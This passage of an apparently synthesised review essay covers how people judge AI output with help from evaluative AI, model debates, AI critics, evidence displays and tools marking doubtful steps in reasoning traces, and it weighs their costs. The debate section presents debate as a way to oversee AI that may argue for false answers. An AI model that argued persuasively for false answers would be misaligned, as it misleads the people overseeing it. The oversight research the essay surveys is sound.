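Scores did not differ significantly, but people with evaluative AI took significantly longer than people with only a recommendation. Low use of the evidence can't fully explain the poor result, since 57 of the 91 people with evaluative AI opened it in every round.

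Kornowicz describes a more successful experiment by Le and colleagues (2024), in which showing evidence for several options improved people's judgments of house prices without taking more time. Some evidence appeared by default, and people only had to classify prices as low, medium or high. Income may also be a poor test of evaluative AI, because you can't tell what a particular person earns from their age and education.

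### Debates between models

In an AI debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge decides which is right. Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They hoped that a false claim would be harder to defend than to expose.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) summarise the early tests of debate in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate worked better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text the judge could not see. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between strong models helped weaker judges in the same situation, and that more persuasive debaters improved the results. Debate was not consistently better than answering directly when the judge had the same information as the debaters.

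Two newer trials tested debate on topics people already had beliefs about. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 68 people who held either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. Participants judged factual claims, such as whether homemade masks block the virus less well than surgical ones, before and after an exchange with GPT-4o. In some sessions, two copies of the model debated, citing sources, and the participant could question them. In others, a single copy argued for one answer, which was wrong about half the time. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with the single copy.

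In a study by Carro and colleagues, people who read a short debate about an unfamiliar technology, such as supersonic aircraft, improved in accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (*p* = 0.028), while people who talked to a single adviser went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group's gain is partly due to its unusually low start, below the 50% expected from guessing. The final scores are a fairer comparison, but the 8.8-point gap between them is less conclusive. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people, which would mean the true difference could be anywhere from 6 points in the adviser's favour to 24 in favour of debate.

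Combining several people's judgments may help more. When the researchers took the majority vote of small groups, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Discussing the debate with other people did not improve accuracy further.

Neither trial compared debate with just giving people the AI's own answer. If an AI were right 90% of the time, people who accepted its answers would be far more accurate than the judges in either trial. Debate would therefore be most useful where nobody knows how much to trust the AI, or where its developers suspect it may argue for a false answer.

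### When the criticism is wrong

A model can also criticize an answer without defending another. McAleese and colleagues (2024) tested CriticGPT, which writes critiques of code. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports that CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

A critic will sometimes object to a correct answer. The table shows what can happen then, giving the share of single-adviser sessions in the COVID-19 trial that ended with the right answer.

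| Adviser's position | Adviser right | Adviser wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the person's first answer | 89.6% | 18.9% |
| Disputed the person's first answer | 74.7% | 49.3% |

About three-quarters of people changed their minds when the adviser correctly disputed a wrong answer, and half gave up a right answer when the adviser wrongly disputed it. Across all sessions, people ended up with the adviser's answer 84% of the time when it was right and 63% when it was wrong.

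Debate seems to protect people because someone answers the false criticism. People with mainstream views corrected 43% of their wrong first answers after a debate and 42% after hearing a single adviser. But they abandoned only 13% of their right answers after a debate, compared with 36% after hearing the adviser. Sceptics showed no such clear difference. The two-sided explanations in Palod and colleagues' exam experiment also made people cautious, but nobody rebutted the objections in them.

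Criticism without a rebuttal can replace one kind of error with another. Jain and colleagues note that in earlier research, explanations arguing both for and against an answer made people less likely to accept the AI's wrong answers but more likely to reject its correct ones.

### Making the evidence easier to inspect

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied people who check the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI assistant searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict with a level of confidence. The researchers varied how much of the assistant's output people saw.

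People relied too much on the assistant when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence. Seeing only search results and quotations helped them when the assistant was right and did no harm when it was wrong. *To Believe or Not To Believe* had also found that retrieved passages were a safer aid than a model's explanation.

The researchers were most interested in the 280 sentences, out of 1,918, on which the assistant was least confident. Its verdicts on these were right 60.5% of the time, while the majority vote of unaided people was right 71.3% of the time. When people's votes were used for these sentences and the assistant's verdicts for the rest, overall accuracy was 89.3%, compared with 87.7% for the assistant alone. It rose to 91.3% when people also saw the evidence. But as people became better at the task, the evidence stopped helping, and the displays with more of the assistant's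 opinion made them less accurate.

Reasoning traces are harder to inspect than a few quotations, so some researchers have built tools that mark suspicious steps. *When the Chain Breaks* describes one, ReasonDiag, which splits a trace into sentences and identifies which earlier sentences each one depends on. It then checks factual claims against web pages and translates logical steps into formulas so a program can test whether each conclusion follows. A diagram marks the doubtful steps in red and shows which later steps depend on them.

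In one case, a mathematics student started at a wrong answer and followed the red lines back to a subtraction in which the model had borrowed from the thousands column without reducing the digit there. The student had to inspect only a few of the trace's 97 steps to find the mistake.

Most of the tool's warnings were false alarms in a test on 13 traces. It found 80% of the wrong sentences on average, but only 31% of the sentences it marked were wrong. When simply asked to judge each sentence, GPT-5 found fewer of the errors (66%), but a larger share of the sentences it marked were wrong (43%).

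Sixteen people rated ReasonDiag 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors, though some found the diagram hard to read when many lines crossed. The researchers did not measure how many errors participants found or how long they took, and nobody did the same task with plain text for comparison. Other tools, such as the iGraph of Zhou and colleagues (2025), also draw reasoning as a graph but do not mark errors.

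Highlights are simpler, but they can mislead. Conklin and North cite a study in which highlighted reasoning helped people recognise right answers but could also make wrong ones more persuasive. In a code-completion study they also cite, highlighting words by how uncertain the model was did not help programmers as much as highlighting code they were likely to edit. This may be one reason the uncertainty highlights in the experiment by Bo and colleagues helped so little.

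Conklin and North propose ranking reasoning steps by their uncertainty multiplied by how much of the later reasoning depends on them. A doubtful figure used to reach the final answer would rank above an equally doubtful remark that no later step uses. They have not yet tested this with users.

### Counting the costs

The table compares what these designs gain and lose by applying the rates from the experiments to 100 questions, 20 of which the AI gets wrong. For the last three designs, all 100 are questions on which the person and the AI initially disagree.

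| Design | Wrong AI answers avoided | Change in right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive forcing | 3.2 | about −4 |
| Reminder to verify | 2.4 | +4.0 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 3.6 | −11.2 |
| Answer left unstated | 3.8 | −6.4 |

The last column covers the 80 questions that the AI gets right. With every design except the reminder, people lose more right answers than they avoid wrong ones, and the reminder's benefit may be luck. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, leaving the answer unstated helps overall only when the AI is wrong in more than about 30% of disagreements, and the highlights help only above about 44%. These designs make more sense where accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

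These designs also take time. A 30-second wait on each of 100 questions adds up to 50 minutes. If the AI is wrong on 20 of them and the wait works as well as the forcing designs did on average, it prevents about three wrong answers, or roughly one for every 16 minutes of waiting. If the AI is wrong on only five, it prevents one per hour of waiting. Rahman and colleagues report that each of their tasks took about 11 minutes. At that pace, 100 debates would take more than 18 hours and give people about seven more right answers than they had before the debates. That might be worthwhile for a major medical or legal decision, but not for everyday questions.

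Checking only the doubtful answers saves most of this time. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, the 280 least certain sentences were 15% of the total but contained about 47% of the assistant's mistakes. No one would check the sentences the assistant was more confident about, which contained the other 53% or so.
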